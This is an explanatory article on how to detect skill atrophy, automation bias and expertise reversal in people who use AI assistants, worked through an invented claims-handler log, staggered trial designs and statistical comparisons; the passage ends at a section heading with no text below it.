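# Measuring skill atrophy, automation bias and expertise reversal from logged user interaction data

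## What the three mechanisms are and what a log records

Software that assists people at work usually keeps an interaction log, a time-stamped record of what appeared on a user's screen, what the user did next and, if known, the outcome. Researchers and employers analyse these logs to find out how automated help affects the people who use it. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers start using an AI assistant in January, and by summer the log shows that each handler closes more claims a day than before. The insurer also wants to know whether the handlers could still do the work without the assistant, but the number of closed claims doesn't measure that.

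Psychologists have described three mechanisms by which help can leave people worse off. Skill atrophy occurs when disuse causes a person's unassisted performance to fall below the level they had already reached. Automation bias occurs when a person follows wrong automated advice, or misses a problem the system did not flag, even though available information shows that the system is wrong. Expertise reversal occurs when help that benefits less skilled users does not benefit more skilled ones, or harms them.

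A car's navigation system can cause all three. A driver who once knew the city but has followed spoken directions for years may no longer remember the routes when the device breaks, which is skill atrophy. A driver shows automation bias by following the device's instruction into a closed road despite a sign announcing the closure, or by overlooking the sign because the device gave no warning. Expertise reversal occurs when the directions help a newcomer cross town faster but slow down a taxi driver who knows a better route.

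### Where the ideas come from

Concern about skill atrophy predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators of automated industrial plants lose physical skills they don't use. Earlier studies had shown that experienced operators bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing around the target. Bainbridge wrote that a once-experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", and argued that knowledge fades too, because quick recall depends on frequent use. The loss shows when operators have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and did not measure any decline.

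Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to build. This is failed skill acquisition, which means never gaining a skill that unaided practice would have built. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call atrophy "deskilling" and failed acquisition "never-skilling". They add "mis-skilling", in which a trainee picks up a flawed competence that passes for real learning. To show atrophy, an investigator has to know how well the same person once performed unaided. A trainee who has had an assistant since the first day has no earlier unaided performance to compare against, so to show failed acquisition the investigator must find out how similar trainees performed without an assistant.

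A person whose skills are intact can also do badly after taking over from a machine. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over without warning lacks that feel. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish between an expert who has not followed the current situation, one whose competence has deteriorated, and a reviewer who defers to the aid.

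Cockpit research in the 1990s studied that last problem, deference. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They described automation bias as a mental shortcut in which the pilot uses the automated cue instead of actively looking for information. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on related experiments, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite that information.

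One of Skitka's experiments shows how to tell automation bias from justified trust. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions and missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those unannounced events.

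Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the events where it was silent or gave a wrong instruction. Relying on such an aid is therefore not foolish in itself. The errors counted as bias because accurate gauges, in plain view, contradicted the aid. Without those gauges, following the aid would have been reasonable even when it was wrong. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82 percent on average when the true figure was 94.

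Students using a joystick differ from airline captains, but the pattern is not limited to students. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to errors of both omission and commission. A related problem, complacency, arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

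Expertise reversal comes from a different field, the psychology of instruction. *The expertise reversal effect* (Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues, 2003) reviewed studies of teaching techniques designed to reduce the load on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. These techniques can be highly effective with beginners. Experienced learners already have organised knowledge in long-term memory that reduces this load, so the techniques can lose their value or do harm.

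The original studies of expertise reversal were about how well people learn from instruction, while an employer's log mostly shows how well they perform with help, so applying the idea to office work needs its own evidence. The name also implies that help which benefits beginners makes experts do worse. An assistant that saves beginners an hour a day and experts ten minutes does not meet that definition, because the experts still gain.

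### What a log contains

The following invented extract shows what the insurer's log might look like. Handler 14 has been in the job for nine years, and Handler 52 started in January, when the insurer introduced the assistant.

| Date | Handler | Assistant | Advice shown | Evidence in the claim file | Seconds | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec | 14 | not yet installed | none | policy excludes storm damage | 410 | refuse | refuse |
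| 2 Mar | 14 | on | pay | cover lapsed before the accident | 35 | pay | refuse |
| 2 Mar | 14 | on | no warning | insurer paid this claim in February | 50 | pay | refuse |
| 3 Mar | 52 | on | pay | nothing unusual; receipt later proves forged | 40 | pay | refuse |
| 3 Mar | 52 | on | refuse | policy excludes flood damage | 45 | refuse | refuse |
| 9 Jun | 14 | down | none | policy excludes storm damage | 380 | pay | refuse |

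The last column is the ground truth, a record of the correct decision that is independent of both the assistant's verdict and the handler's. It is often the hardest field to fill, because the insurer needs an audit, an investigation or some later event to establish what the correct decision was.

To detect commission errors, an analyst needs the advice, the decision, the ground truth and the evidence available to the handler. The lapsed policy on 2 March is a commission error because the file contradicted the advice and the handler paid anyway. Handler 52 also accepted wrong advice on the forged receipt on 3 March, but that isn't a commission error because nothing in the file revealed the forgery. Without the evidence column, the two cases would look identical in the log. Counting accepted advice is no substitute because it would include the flood claim, where handler 52 was right to follow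 the assistant.

Measuring omission errors requires log entries for cases in which a problem existed but the assistant displayed no advice, such as the duplicate claim of 2 March. A system that writes an entry only when it displays advice would not record these cases.

To measure skill atrophy, we need log entries from when the assistant was absent. Handler 14 correctly refused a storm claim in December and wrongly paid one in June, during an outage. These two claims are not enough to establish atrophy, because the June claim may have been harder or the outage may have left the handler rushed. A test needs many comparable unassisted cases from the same person, before and after a period of assisted work. It also needs a record of how much the person practised unaided in between, since disuse is part of the definition. Handler 52 has no unassisted entries, so we cannot tell from the log whether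 this handler ever learned to judge a claim. Even if the handler were tested unaided, the results would need to be compared with those of recruits who trained without the assistant.

Measuring expertise reversal requires knowing how skilled people were before the assistant was introduced, and how people at different skill levels perform with and without its help. Years in the job are a weak proxy for skill. Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach more strongly than total flight experience did.

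No field in the table records attention. An entry can show that a handler opened the policy document, but not that the handler read it. Paper logs had the same problem. Plant managers made operators keep them to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Why assisted output cannot reveal unassisted skill

Assisted performance depends on both the person and the tool, and a single total does not show how much each contributed. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes two junior analysts who write indistinguishable memos, one with substantial AI help and the other unaided. Only the second analyst has had the practice, and any productivity measure that counts memos misses that difference.

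*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) gives an economic model of how this can happen. A worker's total input to a task is x = e + h(s, a), where e is effort and h is the joint contribution of the worker's skill s and the assistance a. Output rises with x, with diminishing returns, and each unit of effort is equally burdensome to the worker. The worker adds effort until the extra output no longer justifies it. The total input at that point, x*, does not depend on skill. So a strong worker and a weak one who both need some effort to reach x* produce the same output, but the weak one works harder.

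In the same model, skill grows faster the more effort a person exerts, and it can slip back at any time. A better assistant reduces effort, which lets skill drift down. More assistance does not lower output at any fixed level of skill, but it can lower a workforce's output over the long run because it also lowers people's skill. Signs of effort, such as the seconds column in the insurer's log, may therefore contain information about skill that output lacks. These signs are ambiguous, though, because a handler who gets faster may have become either more able or less careful.

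Gan and Gan illustrate the gap between assisted and unassisted performance with a numerical model. In it, an organisation's staff look for errors alongside an automated checker, and the organisation decides how much practice to pay for. With the most informative checker it detects 99.3 percent of errors, against 86.8 percent with the least informative. But the most informative checker makes practice look unnecessary, so the organisation pays for none. When that checker first fails, detection drops to 21.5 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for the organisation with the least informative checker. These figures depend on the model's chosen parameters, and nobody has observed them in a workplace. They do show that a workplace that performs better than another with assistance can perform worse without it.

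Even if an AI assistant nearly always works, an employer needs workers who can take over when it fails or meets a case outside its range. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats this skill as human capital and measures it as the amount of work a worker completes correctly unaided. Workers can take their skill to another job, so part of the return on preserving it goes to them or to their next employer. In the paper's model, a firm whose staff cannot leave keeps its least skilled workers most involved in the work, because they need to improve the most before they are a useful fallback. If workers can leave, the firm may instead favour its more skilled workers, who are the most drawn to a job that builds skill. Under either policy, the firm has to know what its staff can do unaided.

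Managers may also have little reason to look for skill loss. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who weighs immediate productivity against the erosion of a worker's skill. In the trap, the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without AI. This can happen when the decision-maker looks less far ahead than the worker, or when the firm ignores what skill is worth to the worker personally. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends the model to whole organisations, notes that short-run output rises whenever firms adopt AI in the original model, so managers can't use it to tell harmful deployments from harmless ones.

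Atrophy can make an assistant look more valuable than it is. Suppose a claims handler correctly settled 10 claims a day before the assistant was introduced, settles 14 with it, and settles 8 when it is down. Comparing 14 with 8 suggests that the assistant adds six claims a day, but the handler used to settle two of those six without it. Aouad and colleagues report a related argument by the economists Bondi and Johnson that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity, partly because of skill atrophy.

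### A proposal to predict the mechanisms and test them in logs

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose to build this kind of question into the evaluation of AI systems from the start. They argue from 28 documented deployments, in fields such as education, healthcare and software engineering, that good scores on standard tests of a model often fail to turn into benefits for its users. What evaluators should measure instead, in their view, is utility, which they define as the change in a person's capability:

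U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of indicators, such as decision quality or retention, for a given person, goal and setting. They prefer to keep the indicators separate, because in a single weighted score gains to one group can hide harm to another.

The definition leaves open whether C(before) is the person's capability before ever using the system or their unassisted capability on the same date. For the handler above, assisted performance minus unassisted performance on the same day is 14 − 8, a utility of +6, which measures help in the moment. Unassisted performance now minus unassisted performance before the assistant is 8 − 10, or −2, which measures a lasting change. Both figures are correct, but if an evaluator reports only one without naming the reference point, the insurer can't tell which effect it measures.

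The proposal has four stages. First, evaluators list who the system affects and what those people are trying to achieve. Second, they choose the capabilities that matter for each group, along with valid indicators of them. Third, they name the mechanisms through which using the system might change those capabilities, including skill atrophy, automation bias and expertise reversal. Each mechanism should yield a testable prediction about particular users over time. Fourth, they measure utility by comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together, following users over time, reporting subgroups separately, and checking whether the predicted mechanisms appear in the interaction traces. Evaluators also log every "suggestion-action-outcome tuple" so that outsiders can recompute the result.

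Evaluators link the stages by preregistering a machine-readable plan before deployment. The plan fixes the outcomes, expected mechanisms, comparison groups, timetable and subgroups. If an insurer first opened its log in June and picked whichever indicator looked good, a plan filed the previous December would expose the switch. The plan cannot supply missing data, however. A record of suggestion, action and outcome provides part of what a test for commission errors requires, but by itself it does not include the contrary evidence available to the user or the unassisted cases needed to test for atrophy.

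In the expertise reversal effect that Kalyuga and colleagues identified, experienced learners lose the benefit of an instructional method. Mondal and Bhardwaj instead describe it as initially low-performing users learning less than competent peers, which is a widening gap between weak and strong learners. That description needs correcting before anyone preregisters it, because an evaluator who used it would look for the wrong pattern and might report a widening gap as a reversal.

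Mondal and Bhardwaj's main illustration is DevAssist, a hypothetical coding assistant that a large organisation considers giving to 5,000 engineers. Its utility scores are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review, and a simulated junior engineer loses 23 percent of unassisted skill. These figures are also hypothetical, so they show how a report might look but are not evidence about real engineers. Mondal and Bhardwaj also do not work through a test of any of the three mechanisms. They ask for explicit predictions, but they do not specify how large a fall in unassisted performance would count as atrophy, after how much assisted work it should appear, or which pattern in the traces would show that a predicted mechanism had not occurred.

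## The prediction each mechanism makes

To predict skill atrophy, automation bias or expertise reversal in a log, an evaluator has to name two sets of decisions and state in advance which should turn out better. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not specify these. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) provides much of what is needed for people who make many decisions with an algorithm's advice. It defines four effects, each the difference between two average outcomes.

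### Four effects of repeated assistance

Suppose the insurer tests its claims handlers before introducing the assistant, and they average 68 points out of 100. Six months later it tests them again, in four groups of similar people:

| Assistance during the six months | Assistance on the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| never | no | 70 |
| never | yes, for the first time | 80 |
| always | yes | 76 |
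| always | no, withdrawn for the test | 66 |

Write Y(past, now) for the average score, where 1 means that a group had assistance and 0 means that it did not. The handlers who lost the assistant for the test, for instance, score Y(1,0) = 66. The four effects are:

- **Global effect:** τ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 76 − 70 = +6. This is the difference between always having assistance and never having it.
- **Immediate effect:** δ = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 80 − 70 = +10. This is what assistance adds for someone who receives it for the first time.
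- **Habituation effect:** Δ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = 76 − 80 = −4. This compares a long-term user with a first-time user on the same day.
- **Skilling effect:** λ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 66 − 70 = −4. This compares people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it.

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. The first-time users' score, Y(0,1), appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which here is 10 − 4 = 6.

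The skilling effect is not part of that sum, but it determines how much an outage can exaggerate an assistant's value. Comparing long-term users' scores with and without the assistant gives τ − λ, which here is 76 − 66 = 10 points, although the global effect is only 6.

Splitting the global effect also helps explain why an assistant's benefit changes over time. Suppose the assistant added 12 points on the day it arrived, before anyone had habituated to it, and the global effect has since fallen to 6. Habituation accounts for 4 of the lost points. The other 2 come from a fall in the immediate effect, from 12 to 10, which is not caused by long exposure. The handlers may have become better at the job without help, or the claims may have changed.

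### Staggered starts and withdrawals

Nobody can be a first-time user and a long-term user on the same day, so a trial has to estimate these effects by comparing different people. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which a lottery decides when each person's assistance starts or stops. With three periods, the trial needs six groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Share of people |
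|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off | 22% |
| B | off | off | on | 18% |
| C | off | on | on | 16% |
| D | on | off | off | 11% |
| E | on | on | off | 13% |
| F | on | on | on | 19% |

In period 3, the difference B − A estimates the immediate effect, F − B the habituation effect, F − A the global effect and E − A the skilling effect. The rounded shares in the last column come from a formula in the paper that minimises the worst-case total squared error across the four effects. Group A is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it.

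The design extends one from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), which staggered only when treatment started. That paper's example of habituation was a promotional campaign whose recipients gradually learn to ignore its emails. Staggering the withdrawals too lets researchers also estimate the skilling effect.

A drawback of this design is that each comparison leaves some people out. Groups C and D contribute nothing to the four estimates in period 3, whereas a trial that assigned everyone to "always" or "never" would use all of them to estimate the global effect. The insurer could still compare group D with group A in period 3 to see whether a loss persists after a second period without assistance, which none of the four effects measures.

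Many trials instead randomise each decision, so that the same handler sees advice on one claim and none on the next. This works if a handler treats every claim afresh. If behaviour adapts, the trial gives a biased answer, because its participants have had only part of the exposure that everyday use would bring. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias with a simple model of growing reliance, in which the probability that a person's decision agrees with the algorithm's recommendation is

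q = q₀ + β₁Z + β₂SZ

Z is 1 if the person sees the recommendation and 0 otherwise. Without seeing it, the person agrees with it at rate q₀. Seeing it for the first time raises agreement by β₁. S is a running average of past exposure, so β₂ is the extra agreement that comes with constant use. Under constant assistance S approaches 1, but if a coin toss decides whether to show each recommendation, S stays near one half. A trial randomized this way therefore measures only about half of the growth in reliance.

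For a yes-or-no decision, extra agreement helps whenever the algorithm is right and hurts whenever it is wrong. If it is right with probability μ, and the trial displays advice on a share p of decisions, then a long trial misses the true global effect by

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β₂

With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.2, the estimate is 8 percentage points too low. If people become more likely to ignore the algorithm each time they see it make a mistake, the trial instead overstates the benefit, because its participants see fewer mistakes than everyday users would.

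Both calculations assume that unassisted skill stays intact. If it declines, randomising each decision also makes the assistant look better, because the unassisted decisions come from people who use the assistant for other decisions and have lost skill.

The double wedge avoids these biases but is less precise. In one set of simulations of growing reliance, it needed more than about 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than decision-by-decision randomisation when β₂ was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when β₂ was 0.05. The median trial in a review by Wang and Baiocchi had 89 people. In most trials, therefore, the reason to use the double wedge is to estimate the other three effects, which randomising each decision cannot recover without further assumptions about how behaviour changes.

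That review covered 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6 percent) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or lingered after withdrawal. The count is approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the papers, and one researcher checked the extracted data and corrected this item for 36 trials. Even so, most trials in this field provide little evidence about atrophy or habituation.

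The theory assumes that one person's assistance does not affect a colleague's decisions. If handlers in the same office swap tips about the assistant, this assumption fails and the insurer would have to randomise whole offices. The theory also assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision, so it does not cover a chatbot that writes long answers and adapts to its user. The four comparisons still make sense as questions about such a system.

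### Skill atrophy and missed learning

Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative skilling effect as a sign of "deskilling". Skill atrophy predicts the pattern in the insurer's test, where the skilling effect is −4 and the handlers who lost the assistant fell from their starting level of 68 points to 66.

If their score were 69 instead of 66, the skilling effect would still be negative, at 69 − 70 = −1. But these handlers would score one point higher than they did before the assistant arrived, so they would have lost no skill, only learned less than colleagues who practised without help. This is a mild form of failed skill acquisition, and a trial that reported only the skilling effect would give it the same label as atrophy.

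*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a measure with the opposite limitation: it detects atrophy but misses learning that never happened. This "Human Cognitive Drift Rate" is the change in a person's unassisted performance divided by the time between two tests. For the handlers who went from 68 to 66 in six months, the rate is −2/6, or a loss of a third of a point a month. For those who went from 68 to 69, the rate is positive, and the paper's scheme would class their use of the assistant as healthy.

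Showing atrophy therefore requires both comparisons. If the never-assisted handlers had fallen from 68 to 65 and the others from 68 to 66, both groups would have a negative drift rate, but the skilling effect would be +1. The decline would then probably be due to something that affected both groups, such as a harder second test.

Atrophy results from disuse, so it also predicts where the loss should appear. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the kind of assistance a system provides from the share of the thinking the user does. Two handlers may have the same assistant, but one reads the file and reaches a view before looking at the advice, while the other goes straight to the advice. Atrophy should be worse in the second handler, and worst in the parts of the job that this handler has stopped doing. That pattern would support the atrophy explanation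 but not settle it, since people choose how much to hand over, and less motivated people may hand over more. Fan found no study that had randomised how much users hand over, as the experiments in the review randomised the interface or access to it.

The timing of the test matters as well. The skilling effect concerns the first decision after assistance disappears, when people may do badly because they have lost track of current work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes a similar point about recent experiments with brief AI help, cautioning that poor unassisted performance immediately afterwards does not establish durable skill loss. Waiting for people to settle in creates the opposite problem, because every unassisted case is practice and they may relearn the skill while the insurer is measuring it. The insurer could get around this by letting handlers read current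 files before the test without deciding any claims, much as Bainbridge's operators came in early to get a feel for the plant.

### How fast skill should fade

A prediction of atrophy is more useful if it includes the size of the loss. The best general estimates come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. An earlier review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), had 189 data points from 53 articles. In the newer analysis, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average) for each month without use, while speed and measures that mix speed with accuracy fell by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed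 measures.

At that rate, three months without practice would lower accuracy by about 0.24 standard deviations. A trial that scores each person once would need roughly 270 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Measuring the same people before and after would reduce that number. A small study that finds no decline over three months is therefore weak evidence against atrophy.

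However, these rates may not apply to office work. The meta-analysis grew out of a dissertation by Tatel (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, which counts something as a procedural skill only if it has a non-verbal motor component. Inserting a breathing tube qualifies, but reciting the steps or answering a multiple-choice test does not. Deciding whether a policy covers a storm mostly takes knowledge and judgement. A handler who reviews an assistant's advice all day also gets some practice, unlike someone who has stopped doing the job. According to the meta-analysis, occasional practice, the type of task and its complexity may affect the rate, and speed and accuracy trade off. A handler may therefore stay accurate by working more slowly, and a test that scores only correct decisions would miss the loss.

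Some researchers have tried to estimate decay rates for AI use directly. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human capability as something that grows with practice and shrinks with delegation. If a person delegates everything, capability shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time, at a rate β. They calculate that rate from an observed decline:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

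The medical estimate uses a 21 percent relative fall, over 12 weeks, in the rate at which doctors detected polyps in unassisted colonoscopies. The formula gives a rate of −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. A model with that rate reproduces the 21 percent fall exactly, but the formula would have found a rate to fit any other fall just as well. The paper acknowledges that a fit to a single time point has "zero degrees of freedom", meaning that no data remain to contradict it.

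Other models fit that one decline equally well. Skill might fall in a straight line, or drop by 21 percent as soon as the assistant arrives and then stay level. By week 24, the constant-proportion model predicts a total loss of 38 percent, the straight line 42 percent and the sudden drop still 21 percent. A second measurement could rule out at least one of these models, and several measurements would be better.

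The inputs also measure different things. For education, Park and colleagues use a 17 percent gap between students who had practised with GPT-4 and a control group who had not. This is a skilling effect that may reflect missed learning, but the model treats it as forgetting. For aviation, 38 percent of pilots failed certain tasks, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38 percent loss of capability. They report a roughly 25-fold difference between their rates, but this compares a rate per teaching session with a rate per month. Converted to months, the colonoscopy rate alone is more than 40 times the aviation rate.

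Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but they concede that such data cannot establish what caused the declines. Their most dramatic predictions are that human capability collapses once AI passes a threshold, and that people who become fully dependent barely recover. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, one that current evidence does not support.

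Recovery is where the models would be easiest to tell apart. In the model by Caosun and Aral, the worker's skill S changes at the rate

dS/dt = κM(1 − u) − κS

where M is the worker's maximum potential, u is the share of work done with AI, and κ sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. A worker who uses AI for half the work drifts towards half of M. If the worker then stops using AI, skill climbs back and closes half the remaining gap in about 2.3 years. That figure follows from an assumed κ of 0.3 a year and is not a measurement. In Park and colleagues' model, someone whose skill is close to zero would barely improve over the same period. An employer would have to follow people for months or years after withdrawing the assistant to find out which is closer to the truth.

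### Automation bias: wrong advice against no advice

Automation bias predicts that people make more errors when they see wrong advice than when they decide the same cases without advice. The comparison has to use the same cases, or cases randomly assigned to be decided with or without advice, because an assistant tends to be wrong on cases that are also difficult for people. For example, if claims handlers wrongly decide 45 of 100 claims after seeing wrong advice, and similar handlers without advice would get 30 of those claims wrong, the advice caused a net 15 errors. For omission errors, the equivalent comparison is between the problems people miss when the assistant is running but silent and those they miss when they have no assistant.

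A log can support this test if the system keeps recording advice that it does not display, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The insurer can then compare claims on which handlers saw wrong advice with claims on which the wrong advice was hidden. Extra errors on the claims where handlers saw the advice count as automation bias only if the handler had information that contradicted it.

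The habituation effect is a poor substitute for this test. Imagine 100 yes-or-no claims, on 90 of which the assistant is right:

| Group | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time users | 88 | 4 | 94 |
| Long-term users who over-rely | 90 | 9 | 91 |
| Long-term users who ignore advice | 83 | 2 | 91 |

Both groups of long-term users have a habituation effect of −3. The over-reliant group has stopped catching the assistant's mistakes, while the other group has started to dismiss good advice, as hospital staff may do after too many false alarms. More training in checking the advice might help the over-reliant users but would do little for people who already distrust it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which change has occurred. If the log includes ground truth, the insurer can tell the two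 apart by counting responses to right and wrong advice separately.

A positive habituation effect does not rule out automation bias either. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing reliance, people come to agree with the algorithm more often whether it is right or wrong. If it is right more than half the time, they make more correct decisions overall, even though they also accept more wrong advice.

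### Expertise reversal: an effect that changes sign

Expertise reversal is a prediction about how the effect of help depends on skill. Suppose the insurer grades its handlers from 1 to 5 in an unaided test before the assistant arrives, and then assigns assistance at random. The simplest form of the prediction is a straight line:

effect of help = b + d × skill

The effect changes by d for each additional grade, and b is what the effect would be at a skill of zero. With b = 12 and d = −4, help adds 8 points at grade 1 and 4 points at grade 2, makes no difference at grade 3, and subtracts 4 points at grade 4 and 8 at grade 5. The line crosses zero where skill equals −b/d, which is 12/4 = 3.

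Expertise reversal predicts that the benefit crosses zero within the range of skill that people actually have. A negative d alone is not enough for this. With b = 12 and d = −2, the benefit shrinks from 10 points at grade 1 to 2 points at grade 5. It would reach zero at grade 6, which does not exist, so every handler gains.

Caosun and Aral's model shows how such a line could arise. In it, a worker with skill S produces S alone and, when using AI for a share u of the work, produces

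(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is what the worker still does unaided. In the second, α is the part of AI's contribution that does not depend on the worker, β is the part that grows with the worker's skill, and γ reflects diminishing returns. Subtracting S leaves the effect of help:

u(α − γu) + u(β − 1)S

This is a straight line in skill, and it slopes downwards whenever β is less than 1. The insurer's numbers follow if each grade is worth 8 points of unaided output and AI takes over all the work (u = 1), with α − γ = 12 and β = 0.5. A grade 1 handler produces 8 points alone and 16 with AI. A grade 5 handler produces 40 alone and 32 with AI, because the assistant replaces all 40 points of the handler's own work with 12 plus half of 40.

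Experts who can choose freely when to use the tool, and who judge it well, may decline help wherever it would harm them. An ordinary log would then lack the negative half of the line. The insurer therefore needs to assign assistance, or at least record when handlers could have used it and did not.

A shrinking benefit can depend on the scale of measurement in a way that a reversal cannot. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain that when two groups both benefit but one benefits more, changing the scale can make the difference between their benefits vanish. Suppose the assistant raises a novice from 4 claims an hour to 5, and an expert from 10 to 11. Both gain one claim an hour, but measured in minutes per claim, the novice goes from 15 to 12 and saves 3 minutes, while the expert goes from 6 to about 5.5 and saves half a minute.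 Whether the novice benefits more therefore depends on the unit. If help instead raises novices' scores and lowers experts', it does so on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. Claims about who forgets faster also depend on the scale, since an equal loss in percentage points may represent unequal losses of knowledge.

A ceiling on scores can also look like the weaker form of expertise reversal, in which experts gain nothing from the assistant. An expert who already decides 98 percent of claims correctly can improve by at most 2 percentage points, however good the assistant is. Harder claims would leave room to measure a benefit.

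Because b and d are estimates, the crossing point is uncertain. *Distinguishing Ordinal and Disordinal Interactions* presents a form of regression that estimates the crossing point directly, with an interval around it. If the insurer's interval ran from grade 2.5 to 3.5, the data would support a reversal within its workforce. An interval from 3 to 9 would not rule out that all its handlers benefit.

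### Predictions and rival explanations

| Mechanism | Prediction | Contrary result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill atrophy | After assisted work, people score lower unaided than they did before, and lower than similar people who never had assistance | Unaided scores stay at or above their earlier level, in a study large enough to detect the expected loss | Brief disruption when assistance disappears |
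| Failed skill acquisition | Learners with assistance gain less unaided skill than similar learners without it | Both groups gain equally | The assisted learners were less able or less motivated from the start |
| Automation bias | People make more errors with wrong advice than on the same cases without advice, or miss more problems when the aid is silent than when it is absent | Error rates are the same with and without the aid | People had no usable evidence against the advice or the silence, so trusting the aid was reasonable |
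| Expertise reversal | Help benefits less skilled people but has no benefit for more skilled ones, or harms them | The benefit remains positive at every skill level | Experts had little room to improve on the chosen score |

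## Turning interaction records into measures

To test any of these predictions, the insurer has to turn a stream of raw events into decisions that it can compare. One claim may leave twenty entries in the log, as the handler opens the file, reads the advice, checks the policy, saves a verdict and later corrects it. An analyst can work through such a log in five steps:

1. Define the unit. For the insurer, this is one handler's final verdict on one claim. Counting entries instead would give most weight to the claims that handlers reopened.
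2. Join the advice, the action and the ground truth. If the assistant revised its advice, the analyst needs the version that the handler saw.
3. Mark each decision as assisted or unassisted.
4. Fix each handler's skill measure before anyone uses the assistant.
5. Compare the sets of decisions that the prediction names.

Analysts need a rule for which decisions count as assisted, because a claims handler may have had the assistant available without opening it, or may have asked a chatbot on a private phone. Grouping decisions by whether the assistant was available is safer than grouping them by whether the handler used it, since handlers may turn to it mainly for the claims they find hardest.

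Analysts should also use separate unaided tests to grade handlers' skill and to calculate their gains. Suppose every handler truly scores 70 unaided and 78 with the assistant, but luck moves each unaided test score up or down by 5 points. If the analyst uses one unaided test for both purposes, handlers who scored 65 seem to gain 13 points and those who scored 75 seem to gain 3. The assistant appears to help weaker handlers more, although everyone gains 8. Calculating the gains from a second unaided test removes this false pattern.

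### Agreement, wrong advice and excess errors

Suppose the log now holds 1,000 pay-or-refuse decisions in which handlers saw advice:

| Advice | Decisions | Handler followed it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 900 | 870 | 96.7% |
| wrong | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| all | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

The agreement rate is 93 percent, mostly because the assistant is usually right. The wrong-advice acceptance rate, 60 percent, is more informative, but it includes errors that handlers would have made anyway. If comparable handlers without the assistant make the same error on 25 of the 100 claims where the assistant was wrong, the excess is 60 − 25 = 35 percentage points. This excess estimates automation bias if the files contradicted the advice.

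Although the log holds 1,000 decisions, the estimate depends on only 100 of them. If the comparison group also decided 100 claims and every decision were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 22 to 48 points. It should be wider if a few handlers made most of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

The same log can also show that the assistant improves accuracy overall. Suppose the unassisted handlers decide 720 of the other 900 claims correctly. The advice then prevents 150 errors on those 900 and causes 35 on the rest, so correct decisions rise from 795 to 910.

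### What each measure can mistake for over-reliance

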